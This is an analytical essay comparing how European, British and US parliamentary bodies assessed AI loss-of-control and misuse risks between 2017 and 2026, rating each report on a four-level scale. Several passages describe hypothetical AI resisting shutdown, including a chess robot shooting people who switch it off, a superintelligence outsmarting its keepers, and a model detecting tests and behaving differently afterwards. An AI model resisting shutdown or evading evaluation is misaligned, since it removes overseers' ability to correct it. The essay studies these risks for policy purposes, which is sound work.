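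He then applied the same standard to the industry's promises, arguing that the gap between today's AI and the paperclip machine also separates today's AI from systems that would fit smoothly into society and make everyone healthier, richer and happier. He called both unrealistic, the first a scare story and the second marketing, and observed that technical and commercial people often complain about dystopias while supplying the utopias. This is a fair criticism of anyone who uses AI's great future to justify spending but laughs at the dangers of equally powerful AI.

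The comparison is not exact, though. Benefits can arrive in pieces, and Boucher cited early cancer diagnosis as one that already existed. Delaying a benefit does harm, but people can usually still get it later, whereas nobody can undo the loss of control in his paperclip story.

Boucher still gave legislators two reasons to consider extreme scenarios. First, some possible effects are so serious that even a very small chance of them requires "at least some reflection", which he called a basic principle of risk assessment. Second, extreme scenarios help people think about milder problems. Someone who has imagined machines ruling humanity may be quicker to notice officials who can no longer overrule an algorithm. His example of a present danger was the 2009 crash of flight AF447, which killed 228 people. He attributed it partly to pilots who relied on automated controls and could not take over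 smoothly when the controls failed.

A legislator could act on the second reason, but measures against over-reliance, such as training pilots to fly by hand, would not stop a system that resisted being switched off. The first reason does concern the extreme case, but "some reflection" has no budget, deadline or responsible body. The briefing therefore rates "described" for loss of control on the four-level scale.

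### Definitions and forecasts in the 2020 study

Boucher (2020), in *Artificial intelligence*, expanded the two briefings into a study of more than 60 pages with a glossary. It has three definitions that matter here:

- Artificial general intelligence "exhibits intelligence in a wide range of contexts and problem spaces", and not only in particular niches.
- Artificial superintelligence has higher levels of general intelligence than typical humans.
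- The singularity is the moment when AI becomes intelligent and autonomous enough to produce AI that is more intelligent and autonomous still.

The definition of AGI requires breadth but sets no level of skill, so a system that did a thousand different tasks poorly might qualify. Later in the study Boucher wrote of AGI "at least as intelligent as a typical human", which is a stricter test. His superintelligence need only exceed a typical person, whereas the term usually means a system far beyond human ability. Given this definition, it is unsurprising that he thought the step from AGI to superintelligence might look like a formality. The glossary entry for the singularity does not mention human control, but the main text adds that the AI would break free from it.

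Boucher stated that AGI "is not possible with current technology" and would need a paradigm shift. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2020) repeated this when it announced the study. Section 2.3 of the study has the reasons. Boucher examined several possible routes to more advanced AI and found large obstacles on each:

- Quantum computers might speed up AI, but a general-purpose one would need about a million qubits, the units in which it calculates. Google's record machine had 54.
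- Engineers might evolve intelligence by simulating populations of artificial neural networks, which are programs loosely modelled on the brain. But these would face problems unlike ours, and might become clever in ways that are of no use to people.
- A digital copy of a human brain would have to simulate 86 billion neurons and about 150 trillion connections. The EU's Human Brain Project had made some progress with mouse brains, but its models were incomplete and ran far slower than real time.

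He gave much less space to the simplest route, continuing to improve existing methods with more computing power. He reported in one sentence that some experts expected this to work, then replied, without citing anyone, that "most experts agree" there are fundamental limits to the current kind of AI. His own reasons were that AI found patterns without understanding them, needed far more information than a person to learn, and could not transfer its abilities well from one task to another.

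A footnote cites the Müller and Bostrom survey from Häggström's essay and gives its median forecast as a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2045. Boucher added that some people thought Bostrom too optimistic about the pace of AI, but noted that Bostrom had predicted in 2014 that a program might beat the world champion at the board game Go within a decade, and that one did so after three years. The study's executive summary includes the statement that AGI was impossible with current technology but omits the survey.

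The survey and the statement can both be right, because experts can believe that AGI needs a paradigm shift and still expect one within 25 years. By Boucher's account, AI research stagnated in the 1990s and recovered through machine learning by the late 2000s. The need for a paradigm shift gives little indication of timing, so his technical reasons did not establish his forecast of "many years to come".

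### Three measures out of 114

Section 3.2 of the 2020 study covers the speculative challenges, which include runaway AI, an "AI winter" (a collapse of interest and funding), mass unemployment, the loss of human autonomy, and artificial consciousness. These are very different kinds of event, and AI winters had already happened in the 1970s and 1990s, but none of them was happening in 2020.

Boucher repeated that extreme outcomes deserve attention even if they are very unlikely, and now asked for "reflection and preparation". On runaway AI, he described the same two versions as before and wrote that today's AI presented no such risks. He cited only Häggström's essay and left out its most important step, the argument that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to stay switched on. The section therefore reports that some people fear a paperclip machine but does not explain why it would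 resist its owners.

The study's longest chapter sets out 114 measures, from tax reform to teaching programming in schools. Three of them are explicitly about runaway or self-improving AI, which is less than 3%:

- Governments could control the pace of development, for example by limiting research to small steps and leaving time for the public and experts to evaluate each one. Boucher cited Bostrom's argument that a slow rise in AI's abilities might be easier to manage than a rapid one.
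- Countries could collaborate on research into self-improving AI and artificial consciousness, so that the people who would have to coordinate a response already knew one another.
- Developers could wall off an advanced system by disconnecting it from the internet, allowing information to flow only one way, or preventing it from issuing commands that a computer could execute.

A fourth measure, on moratoriums, gives artificial consciousness as an example of something countries might ban. Other measures could help indirectly. For example, Boucher proposed kill switches for ordinary software and warned that people might use them too late. A strict count therefore understates what a legislator could take from the chapter, but the proportion still shows where Boucher thought work was needed.

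The study comes close to the top of the four-level scale for loss of control because Boucher weighed technical evidence and set out actions. He named an advantage of walled-off AI and a possible flaw, that a superintelligence might outsmart its keepers. In response to the flaw, he proposed an "oracle" that could only answer specific questions, but he did not examine the idea further. He gave no drawbacks for the other two measures, not even the obvious one that a country that slows its research may fall behind. The study's rating is "described", though a more generous reader could put it one level higher because of its discussion of walled-off AI.

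### Misuse as a military and security problem

Boucher treated misuse mostly as a present danger. The 2019 briefing and the 2020 study divided it into cyber attack, information warfare and physical combat. AI can help attackers and defenders in hacking and phishing. Bots can influence public debate, and liberal democracies find this hard to counter because their responses may restrict free speech. In combat, the key factor is the human's role. A person may have to approve each strike, may supervise a weapon that acts unless stopped, or may be unable to intervene after launch. Removing the person makes a weapon faster and harder to detect, but in 2020 Boucher warned that two automated sides might escalate a conflict before any human could step in.

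He also explained why controls on military AI are difficult. The software that helps a civilian drone avoid a collision can help a military drone find a target. He concluded that nobody can entirely separate civilian from military development, and that all work on AI has military implications.

None of this concerns biological or chemical weapons. In a different chapter of the 2020 study, while discussing biological material as a distant route to new kinds of AI, Boucher wrote that AI might benefit gene editing and synthetic biology, the engineering of artificial biological systems. He did not consider what someone malicious could do with the same help. That question fit neither the speculative risks, because such misuse would not require AGI, nor the present ones, because he had no incidents to report.

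On misuse for mass harm, the 2020 study barely rates "described", because of the warning about escalation and a sentence on cyber attacks against key systems and infrastructure. The 2019 briefing has neither passage and rates "not mentioned". It covers hacking and autonomous weapons, but not harm on a very large scale.

### An ethics study that sorted by type of harm

Three months before Boucher's study, STOA published *The ethics of artificial intelligence*, which it had commissioned from the University of the West of England. Bird, Fox-Skelly and colleagues (2020) reviewed academic literature and the many ethical guidelines that had appeared by May 2019, and interviewed two experts. They distinguished immediate concerns from longer-term ones such as superintelligence, but grouped issues by what AI might damage, including society, human psychology, the financial system, the law, the environment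 and trust.

Superintelligence therefore appears in the discussion of trust, a few pages after an account of a computer program that graded teachers in Houston. Bird and colleagues described the fear that AI could take control of resources, outcompete humans and drive them extinct. They also explained how AI could become dangerous, a step Boucher left out. A robot that learns to play better chess might learn to shoot people who switch it off at night, because being off reduces its practice time. They briefly dismissed the danger, writing that "most researchers agree this threat is unlikely to occur", but cited no survey. They still wanted humans to have ultimate oversight, but the reason they gave was to maintain trust in AI.

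Bird and colleagues then examined the off switch in much more detail than Boucher. The difficulty comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Switching the program off stops it from collecting rewards, so it may learn to prevent this. Their study reported three proposals. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had adjusted some learning methods so that a program does not learn to avoid interruptions. Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison suggested a button that diverts the system into a simulated world, where it can collect rewards harmlessly. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed keeping the system uncertain about its true goal, which removes its reason to disable the switch.

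The study includes the objection that an advanced system might anticipate the shutdown button and disable it. It also cites Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz, who argued that such a button is for a system that has already gone wrong, and that designing one draws effort away from keeping today's systems accountable. They preferred to test a system continually in simulated situations without its knowledge, so that people could see bad behaviour before it did harm.

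Bird and colleagues weighed possible actions well but gave no evidence for their view of how likely the danger was. Boucher gave evidence on likelihood but was weaker on possible actions. The ethics study is also rated "described" for loss of control, but a legislator who read both studies would have had most of a proper assessment.

Bird and colleagues also listed 12 kinds of harm that ethical initiatives try to prevent, including existential risk, emotional harm and environmental damage. Their main source on existential risk was the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit concerned with dangers from advanced AI. The institute warns in its principles against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Boucher's statement about AGI did not contradict this, because it was about current technology, but it was easy to read as an upper limit. When Bird and colleagues summed up the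 gaps in existing frameworks, they listed the environment, psychology, the workforce, democracy and finance, but not the control of advanced AI.

The case study on war is rated "described" for misuse for mass harm. It covers robot snipers, drones that deliver explosives cheaply over long distances, and self-driving car bombs. Bird and colleagues wrote that one high-end military aircraft costs as much as a million drones, but at the prices they gave, $100 million for an aircraft and $1,000 for a drone, it costs as much as 100,000.

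### The Swiss study

In April 2020, the Swiss technology assessment body TA-SWISS published a much longer study, the 360-page *Wenn Algorithmen für uns entscheiden* ("When algorithms decide for us"), which had 18 authors (Christen, Mader and colleagues, 2020). It examined the consequences of letting algorithms make decisions in five areas, which the University of Basel's *When Algorithms Decide for us* lists as work, education and research, consumption, the media, and government. Organisations already used such systems in all five.

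The Swiss team largely separated present AI from speculative AI through its choice of subject. It studied how algorithms treat job applicants and taxpayers, a question with no obvious place for superintelligence, so it did not need a view on whether superintelligence was possible. Misuse came up in connection with the media. According to the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *when algorithms become decision makers*, one concern was that people already used AI to create and spread fake news, which both the media and the state then had to identify and refute.

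The Swiss study's narrow scope is easier to defend than a prediction about what AI will be able to do, because a prediction could later be shown to be wrong and a choice of scope could not. But a legislature that relied only on studies of this kind would have no advice on advanced AI, and would not be told that the subject had been left out deliberately.

### What a review of the literature can show

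The two STOA studies, one by Boucher and one by Bird and colleagues, relied mainly on published work by others. This method suits explaining terms, setting out arguments and showing where experts disagree. Footnotes also let members of parliament trace a claim to its author, which was impossible with GAO's anonymous forum. But reviewers cannot test a system, and they can report a consensus only if someone has measured it. Both studies state what "most" experts or researchers think without citing a count, and in both cases the claim makes advanced AI seem less pressing.

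Filtering by readiness kept speculation from drawing attention away from present harms, such as an algorithm wrongly refusing someone a loan, and it exposed exaggerated promises and fears. But readiness describes technology at the time of writing, and legislation takes years. When Boucher finished his study, the European Commission planned to propose AI rules in late 2020. It proposed them in April 2021, and the AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Legislators therefore also need to know how quickly a speculative risk could become a present one and how long a response would take.

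Boucher listed abilities that AI lacked at the time, such as learning from few examples and transferring skills between tasks. He could have treated each as a warning sign and recommended reassessing runaway AI when systems acquired it. Without such signs, a risk stays classed as speculative until somebody decides to write another study. Elsewhere he suggested observatories to monitor AI, but he did not connect them with this list.

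The filter also assumes that each risk belongs to one kind of technology. Boucher tied loss of control to AGI, and since AGI did not exist, he could write that today's AI presented no such risk. The research that Bird and colleagues reviewed suggests that the risk is not confined to AGI. In 2016, Orseau and Armstrong were adjusting existing learning methods, because a program does not need general intelligence to learn that being switched off loses it points. By Boucher's test, that part of the problem was ready for study in 2020.

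## Inquiries run by members of parliament through hearings

Legislators who run an inquiry question experts face to face and then have to agree on a text with colleagues from rival parties, whereas Boucher worked mostly from published writing and was responsible for his own text. Members of the French office OPECST ran such inquiries into AI in 2017 and 2024. A Bundestag commission ran one between 2018 and 2020, and a House of Lords committee ran one in 2024.

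### OPECST's report of 2017

In March 2017 the deputy Claude de Ganay and the senator Dominique Gillot published OPECST's first report on AI, titled (in translation) "For a controlled, useful and demystified artificial intelligence". Their successors Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin (2024) recount in *ChatGPT, et après ?* that the two rapporteurs set AI in a long history of myths and inventions, so that people could tell the technology from the stories about it. The 2017 rapporteurs also wanted every citizen to have a basic knowledge of AI and worried that private American research would dominate the field.

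De Ganay and Gillot heard from people who feared advanced AI. They met Nick Bostrom, whose arguments Häggström later brought to STOA, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook. Russell told them about a January 2015 open letter on the dangers of AI that had prominently featured Stephen Hawking's signature. "We made good use of Stephen Hawking," he said, adding that the operation had been a success. De Ganay and Gillot called people with such fears "techno-pessimists", a label OPECST used again in 2024.

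The rapporteurs made 15 proposals, and Sabatou and colleagues list 12 of them, including a charter for AI and robotics, a national ethics institute, more public research and computing lessons from primary school. The proposal most relevant to loss of control is to favour "safe, transparent and fair" algorithms and robots, but it is mainly about the ethics of ordinary systems. The report rates "described" for loss of control on the four-level scale because the rapporteurs discussed who held these fears, but the listed proposals would do little about it. None of the 12 concerns misuse for mass harm.

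Explaining how AI works is a sensible answer to fears drawn from The Terminator, but it does little to answer Russell, who understood AI and was still worried.

De Ganay and Gillot expected their advice to become outdated and asked for new debates on it as science advanced, but they did not name any development that should trigger a review. A few months later, researchers at Google published the Transformer, the design ChatGPT is based on. OPECST did not begin a second full report until July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT came out.

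### The inquiry of 2024

The governing bureaus of both chambers jointly requested the second report, a rare procedure that marked OPECST's fortieth anniversary. OPECST appointed four rapporteurs from four political tendencies. One of them, Huguette Tiegna, lost her seat in the July 2024 election and could not sign. The remaining rapporteurs were Alexandre Sabatou, a deputy from the far-right National Rally, and the senators Patrick Chaize, a conservative, and Corinne Narassiguin, a Socialist.

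They travelled to Britain, the United States, Brussels and the Netherlands between February and April 2024. Their 13-page list of people heard includes many from French research institutes, ministries, regulators and companies. They also met staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral, though often those who handle government relations. Both people they met at OpenAI worked on international affairs.

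Very few of the people on the list worked mainly on dangers from advanced AI. Two were officials of the UK's AI Safety Institute, and another was Siméon Campos, founder of SaferAI, a French organisation concerned with AI risk. The rapporteurs also heard Yoshua Bengio, although the printed list omits him. They wrote about the Future of Life Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, but the list includes nobody from them.

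This may explain why the rapporteurs mistakenly placed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote that the futurist Ray Kurzweil had directed it. The institute is an independent non-profit in the city of Berkeley, and Kurzweil never ran it.

### Why the rapporteurs called the anxieties irrational

The summary by Sabatou and colleagues opens with a play on the *Communist Manifesto*. A spectre is haunting the world, the spectre of AI, and it feeds "irrational anxieties as much as excessive expectations". The full text, which runs to some 380 pages, offers several reasons for the first half of that phrase:

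- Myths and science fiction shaped what people expect of AI, from the Golem to *Terminator* and *The Matrix*.
- People treat AI systems as if they were human, and so imagine that they could want to overtake or threaten us.
- Some of those who warn about AI believe in transhumanism, a movement to enhance human beings through technology, or have products to sell.
- Existing AI finds patterns in data and does not reason by deduction, which makes general AI uncertain.

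Only the last of these is about whether the danger exists, while the others are about why people believe in it, and a belief with a bad origin can still be true. The rapporteurs also quoted Marie Curie's remark that nothing in life is to be feared and everything is to be understood. They therefore put a long technical account of AI before any discussion of its dangers. That order is reasonable, but someone who understands AI may still worry about it.

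### AGI, the singularity and existential risk

Sabatou and colleagues defined AGI as a system able to perform any cognitive task a human can. They wrote that such a system might then surpass people in all their abilities, which they called the "singularity". Boucher had used the word more narrowly, for the moment when AI can produce better AI without human help. The French definition of the singularity is close to what others call superintelligence, and it does not explain how a system would get there. Sabatou and colleagues adopted Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk as the destruction of life on Earth or a drastic and irreversible loss of its potential.

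Their main conclusion is a ranking. AGI is possible but not at all certain, the singularity is less likely than AGI, and existential risk is less likely than either. If each of these requires the one before it, the ranking follows from the rules of probability. Write *A* for AGI, *S* for the singularity and *E* for an existential catastrophe that results from it. Then

P(*E*) = P(*A*) × P(*S* given *A*) × P(*E* given *S*)

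and because no factor can exceed 1, each further step can only keep the product the same or make it smaller. But the ranking does not make the last figure small. With invented values of 80%, 60% and 25%, AGI has a probability of 80%, the singularity 48% and catastrophe 12%. A legislator who accepted both the ranking and those numbers would have every reason to act. The rapporteurs gave no numbers, so "less probable" in their text could mean one in ten or one in a billion.

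The ranking also leaves out any way of losing control of AI that does not involve superintelligence. Metzinger had described one to the European Parliament in 2018, an arms race in which each side hands more decisions to machines.

On AGI itself, the rapporteurs collected conflicting evidence and did not quite reconcile it. They wrote that AGI was not realistic in the short term but possible in the medium or long term, and that no rational analysis supported claims by people such as Elon Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI that it was almost imminent. On the next page, they wrote that the scaling laws hypothesis made AGI "fairly probable". Scaling laws are the observed tendency of models to improve steadily as developers add computing power and data. Campos had shown them a projection of that growth up to 2032.

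As further evidence of rapid progress, the rapporteurs cited a previously unsolved mathematical problem that a Google DeepMind system had helped to solve in 2023. They also wrote that GPT-4 had reached the level of a researcher in mathematics, based on a social media post by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, about a test called MATH. The test consists of problems from school competitions, so a high score on it in 2024 did not show research-level ability.

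A third example came from Anthropic, whose model Claude 3 wrote during a test that someone seemed to be testing it. The rapporteurs took this as a possible sign that the model could reflect on its own thinking, but they missed its practical importance for regulators. Governments were then setting up institutes to test models, and a model that can detect a test might behave well during it and differently afterwards.

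The rapporteurs cited several researchers who were skeptical of AGI, among them Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who expected current methods to hit a wall. Gérard Berry, a French computer scientist, compared AGI to the perfect storage of electricity, which people keep promising and never achieve. The most recent evidence was an article in *The Information* from 9 November 2024, less than three weeks before OPECST's vote, in which OpenAI employees said the company's next model would be a smaller improvement than the last. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that there was no wall. The rapporteurs reported both positions fairly, but a news story about one unreleased model is weak evidence about the coming decades.

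Narassiguin was firmer when she presented the work to her colleagues. The minutes of the meeting, OPECST's *Examen du rapport « ChatGPT, et après ? »* (2024), record that she called AGI "an uncertain and distant hypothesis", where the written summary has only "uncertain". She also left out the reference to the medium term, much as Comstock had left out GAO's hedge in Washington six years earlier.

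### Judging people by their motives

The rapporteurs sorted opinion into techno-pessimists, moderate pessimists and techno-optimists. They gave the techno-pessimists the most space, but used most of it to describe that group's connections. The section covers Musk's gifts to research institutes, the 2015 letter, and the March 2023 letter, signed by 33,707 people by 2024, that called for a pause in training the largest models. It also has a long box on the history of transhumanism, from Dante to brain implants.

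The rapporteurs theorized that calls for a moratorium and calls for transhumanism are connected. In their view, if AI threatens to overtake humans and nobody can stop it, people will have to merge with machines, and Musk's company Neuralink makes the implants. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist who testified, saw a "double discourse" that helps technology companies sell other products. Laurent Alexandre, an entrepreneur and essayist, cited Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, which he read as showing that Musk wanted the pause so that his own AI company could catch up.

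Alexandre also gave the rapporteurs four scenarios for the arrival of AGI. Humanity could resign itself to being overtaken, ban AI, confine it to a digital world where it could not act on the physical one, or enhance human brains. He thought brain enhancement was the most likely. Campos, whom the rapporteurs placed in the same camp, told them that AI would probably be the cause of his own death, though he was optimistic about its short-term benefits.

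Suspicion of Musk was reasonable, since he signed a letter asking others to pause and launched a competitor the same year. But his motives are not evidence of why the other 33,706 signatories signed, and one of them was Bengio, whom the rapporteurs chose as the leading moderate. The rapporteurs also left out the one-sentence statement on extinction that the Center for AI Safety had published in May 2023. Narassiguin told OPECST it was significant that AI researchers had won the 2024 Nobel prizes in physics and chemistry. Two of those laureates, Geoffrey Hinton in physics and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in chemistry, had signed the extinction statement.

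The rapporteurs also scrutinized the motives of only one side. LeCun, the optimists' main witness, worked for Meta, which had an obvious interest in light regulation of AI. The rapporteurs gave his job title but did not discuss that interest.

The section omits the argument itself, which Häggström had set out for STOA in 2018. Sabatou and colleagues quoted Russell and Peter Norvig's line that with superintelligence the wrong hands might belong to the technology itself, but left out the reasoning behind it. A member of parliament would learn from the section who funds Bostrom's circle, but not why he thinks a machine might resist its owners.

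The rapporteurs were more receptive to Bengio, who described himself as "agnostic" about AGI. He argued that nobody in 2017 had imagined what ChatGPT could do in 2024, so people should prepare for consequences this large even without knowing whether they will come. The rapporteurs called this more scientifically grounded than techno-pessimism, but objected that it still assumed an existential risk. However, Bengio's argument requires only that such a risk is possible, which the rapporteurs themselves accepted.

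They preferred the optimists, who worry about tangible problems in present research, because, in their view, this approach "lends itself better to pragmatic measures" and restores meaning to realistic political action. Legislators do need problems they can act on, but whether a danger is convenient to legislate about has no bearing on how likely it is. Bengio had also proposed measures, such as testing models before their release.

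The report receives a rating of "described" for loss of control. The rapporteurs weighed some evidence on AGI but did not set out the advantages and drawbacks of any action against the risk.

### Misuse without mass harm

The pages on misuse are more practical. They cover disinformation, deepfakes and cybersecurity, though the rapporteurs state that they do not cover every risk. The rapporteurs reproduced a list of ten tactics from a Google study of generative AI misuse, including impersonation, fake accounts, forged documents and automated campaigns. They also relayed a warning from Anssi, the French cybersecurity agency, that attackers could use an AI service as a way into connected systems such as internal mail, plant malicious code in what the AI writes, or steal a model's parameters, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Anssi recommended a risk analysis before training and limits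 on using AI to write critical code.

These threats are real and the precautions are sensible, and the advice is more usable than anything in the section on AGI. But the harms are mostly to organisations, reputations and elections. The section has "large-scale attacks" in its title, but it contains nothing on biological or chemical weapons and little on what would happen if an attack cut off power or water.

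The rapporteurs summarised the interim International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired and presented to them in person. On malicious use, they mention disinformation, influence operations, fraud and scams, but leave out that the interim report also examined whether AI could help people make biological weapons. Their own report does mention biosecurity in a footnote about the Bletchley summit, as one topic of a round table. That footnote is just enough for it to rate "described" for misuse for mass harm.

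### The recommendations and the vote

The rapporteurs made 18 recommendations, five of them for the AI summit that France was to host in February 2025. The first was to adopt a broad approach to AI and "give up the approach turned exclusively towards risks". They wrote that questions about existential risk should not take up too much room at this summit or later ones, because systems already in use posed risks that were "real and certain". They also wanted the summit to discuss education and digital sovereignty, meaning a country's control over its own technology.

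The approach they wanted to give up also covered the benefits of AI. By their own account, highlighting those benefits was one of the five aims of the Bletchley summit. They also wrote that the Bletchley declaration acknowledged existential risks to humanity, but the strongest term it uses for potential harm is "catastrophic".

Another recommendation was to put global AI governance under a new United Nations agency. Others concerned training, copyright, French-language data, public research and a French or European industry covering every stage from chips to applications. None of the 18 recommendations was devoted to controlling advanced AI or testing models for dangerous abilities.

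OPECST met on 28 November 2024 to vote. Its president, Stéphane Piednoir, reminded members that the office's reports should reach the broadest possible scientific consensus and that party politics had no place there. He then asked whether a moratorium like Musk's was a good idea. Narassiguin called it "totally illusory", since any company anywhere could invest in AI. This is a serious objection to a ban by one country, and the exchange was the closest the inquiry came to weighing an action against advanced AI. She did not discuss whether an agreement among the few countries with the largest computers might work better, although the rapporteurs were proposing a UN agency.

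The deputy Joël Bruneau asked whether AI was still a tool, since people had always kept control of the tools that extended their abilities, but AI might come to control itself. Narassiguin answered that it was, for now. She thought other risks were more urgent than existential ones, but added that the question would arise if AGI came, that a human should stay in the loop as a safeguard, and that someone might one day invent a conscious AI. Sabatou agreed that AI was still a tool. He repeated that progress seemed to be slowing, then added that better designs might mean it was not.

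Senator Daniel Salmon objected to others presenting AI's effects on people as inevitable, because countries had managed to set limits on genetics. The difficulty, he said, was that competition made people fear being left behind, and there was a further risk of subjugation. Before the vote he returned to the first recommendation, saying its wording bothered him because it could suggest that OPECST wanted to hide the risks, but that he would vote for the report anyway. Piednoir replied that the risks were real, that the rapporteurs were not neglecting them and that the report was balanced. OPECST kept the wording and adopted the report unanimously.

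The OPECST minutes list ten of the office's 36 members as present, including the three rapporteurs. The unanimous vote therefore shows only that none of those present objected to any one recommendation strongly enough to vote against all 18. The sharper disagreement was about sovereignty. Sabatou wanted France to build as much of its own AI industry as it could, while Narassiguin thought Europe was the right scale. The recommendation calls for a "French or European" industry, which both could accept.

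### The Lords committee's forecasts

Nine months earlier, in February 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee had published *Large language models and generative AI*. The committee heard 41 expert witnesses and received a large body of written evidence. Like the French, its members were wary of a debate that dwelt on extreme dangers, and they told the government that a narrow focus on high-stakes safety would not bring the benefits of AI. Unlike the French, they attached dates and probabilities to those dangers.

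The committee described a catastrophe as an event causing thousands of deaths in the UK and tens of billions in financial damage. The possible causes it considered included the release of a biological or chemical agent, destructive cyber tools and the failure of critical infrastructure. It judged such an event "not likely" within three years but did not rule it out, because nobody yet understood what the next generation of models could do and models that anyone can download were spreading.

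The committee was more confident about existential risks. It thought it "almost certain" that they would not manifest within three years and "highly likely" that they would not within the next decade, but it still wanted the government to monitor them.

"Almost certain" and "highly likely" are more informative than "less probable", but the committee did not make clear what it meant by them. British intelligence analysts use a standard scale on which "almost certain" means about 95% or more and "highly likely" means about 80 to 90%. If the peers were using that scale, they left a 10 to 20% chance that existential risks would manifest by 2034, which few people would call a distraction. They may have meant something looser. It is also unclear whether a risk "manifests" when a dangerous system appears or only when disaster strikes. The committee could have avoided both ambiguities by giving a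 percentage and defining the event.

The committee recognised that the evidence for the forecasts was weak. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told it that catastrophic AI risk had no agreed warning signs like those for pandemics. Without such signs, forecasting the danger is close to guesswork, even for 41 experts. The peers saw no cause for panic but were troubled by the lack of warning signs.

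The committee asked the AI Safety Institute to publish, as an immediate priority, an assessment of the engineering pathways to catastrophe and the warning signs along them, which Boucher's study had needed. It also wanted mandatory safety tests for the most powerful and risky models, and powers for the authorities to suspend a release or order a recall. It rejected a ban on openly available models as disproportionate and probably ineffective, preferring that the institute find ways to track them after release.

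The committee's report reaches the top level, "assessed with evidence and options", on misuse for mass harm because it weighed evidence and compared possible actions. It rates "described" on loss of control because it gives a clear forecast but discusses remedies mostly for misuse and malfunction in general. The Lords returned to superintelligence in a 2026 debate.

### The Bundestag's commission

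The Bundestag set up an Enquete Commission on AI in 2018. Such a commission studies a large subject over several years, with outside experts as full members. This one had 19 members of the Bundestag and 19 experts nominated by the party groups. It delivered its final report in October 2020.

The commission dealt with advanced AI mainly by distinguishing "weak" AI, which performs particular tasks, from "strong" AI, which would match or exceed human intelligence in general. It concentrated on weak AI, because no other kind existed, and on its use in areas such as work, health and public administration. The Swiss study *Wenn Algorithmen für uns entscheiden* had made the same choice that year through its choice of topic. On the four-level scale, the commission's treatment of loss of control through strong AI rates as "set aside".

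### Who testifies and who must agree

| | OPECST, 2024 | Lords committee, 2024 | Bundestag commission, 2018–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of experts | Witnesses before three rapporteurs | Witnesses before the whole committee, and written evidence | Full members, alongside legislators |
| View of advanced AI | AGI possible; existential risk less likely than AGI | Existential risk almost certainly not within three years, and highly likely not within ten | Strong AI outside its main work |
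| What it wanted done | Less attention to existential risk at summits | Published warning signs and mandatory tests | Measures for existing AI |

The subject of an inquiry largely determines who testifies. The French rapporteurs had to cover chips, copyright, schools, jobs and twenty countries' policies, and only one of the well over a hundred people they heard was the founder of a risk organisation. The Lords had a narrower subject, language models, and could ask the chief scientific adviser about warning signs, and her answer shaped a recommendation. Nobody appears to have asked Campos or Bengio the same question in Paris, or if someone did, the answer did not affect the 18 recommendations.

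The three French rapporteurs, from the far right, the centre-right and the left, also needed to agree. They could all say that AGI was uncertain, that Musk was untrustworthy and that France needed its own industry without dividing their parties. Each could have objected to a probability, or to a power to halt the release of a model. But the Lords committee was also cross-party, and its members agreed on both. The need for agreement therefore does not force legislators to be vague, but it makes vagueness easy when, as in Paris, no witness has made a precise proposal that they feel obliged to answer.

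The three bodies also record disagreement differently. Members of a German Enquete Commission can attach dissenting opinions to its report, beside the text they dispute. OPECST prints the minutes of its debate towards the back of the report, so Salmon's two-sentence objection to the first recommendation appears about forty pages after the recommendation.

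## GAO reviews based on literature, company documents and interviews

For its 2018 assessment, GAO heard from 21 experts over two days. When it began assessing generative AI in 2023, it relied on published research, interviews and AI companies' documents about their own models. It published four reports on the subject between June 2024 and July 2025, then two-page briefings on AI agents and malicious use, and in May 2026 a method for comparing countries' strength in AI. The April 2025 report covers risk most fully, but has only one sentence on loss of control.

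### Thirteen questions from two senators

GAO's staff began in June 2023 with a two-page briefing on generative AI, the *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2023). They wrote that the technology could help produce new chemical warfare compounds and might let people with little programming skill launch more effective cyberattacks. The mention of chemical weapons is just enough to rate the briefing's coverage of misuse for mass harm as "described". The staff did not mention loss of control.

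Nine days later two Democratic senators, Edward Markey and Gary Peters, asked GAO for a detailed assessment of the harms of generative AI. Their letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2023), contains 13 questions on subjects such as training data, the theft of models, the workers who label data, and energy use. In the last, the senators ask what is known about risks from "increasingly powerful AI", ranging from injury "up to human extinction", and how to address them.

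GAO accepted the request within weeks, according to FedScoop's *Congressional watchdog agrees to take on generative AI assessment*. It then divided the work into four reports, on how the technology works, how companies train and test it, how it affects people and the environment, and how federal agencies use it. The senators' last question, about extinction, did not get a separate report. It fitted best in the report on effects, but it concerned powerful AI of any kind, and GAO had defined the series around generative AI.

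### Two reports on what companies do

In June 2024 GAO published *Generative AI Technologies and Their Commercial Applications*. Its staff searched the literature from 2022 to 2024 and interviewed eight companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. All eight had made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 to manage the risks of AI.

The staff defined frontier models as the most advanced foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. They wrote that frontier models may carry greater risks "related to fact checking or contextual awareness". This is a mild description, given that the companies making these systems had promised the White House to test whether they could help with biological weapons. The staff did not discuss AGI.

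GAO came closer to the subject when it explained emergent abilities, which nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. These abilities may be unintended and may not become apparent until a developer has finished or released a model. If so, a developer can test a model for every danger it has thought of and still release one with a dangerous ability. Some researchers dispute how suddenly these abilities appear and attribute part of the effect to how tests are scored. GAO did not pursue either point. Its report is rated "not mentioned" for both loss of control and misuse for mass harm.

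The second report, *Generative AI Training, Development, and Deployment Considerations* (October 2024), describes how companies test their models before release. One method is red teaming, in which people act as attackers and look for flaws. Several developers said their red teams cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber capabilities, and autonomous replication. Autonomous replication is a model's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep running there without human help. A model would need this ability to spread beyond its developer's control by itself.

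GAO did not explain why anyone would test for autonomous replication, and a member of Congress unfamiliar with loss of control would probably take it for a technical matter. The report barely qualifies as "described" for both loss of control and misuse for mass harm, because GAO reports that developers take these dangers seriously enough to test for them.

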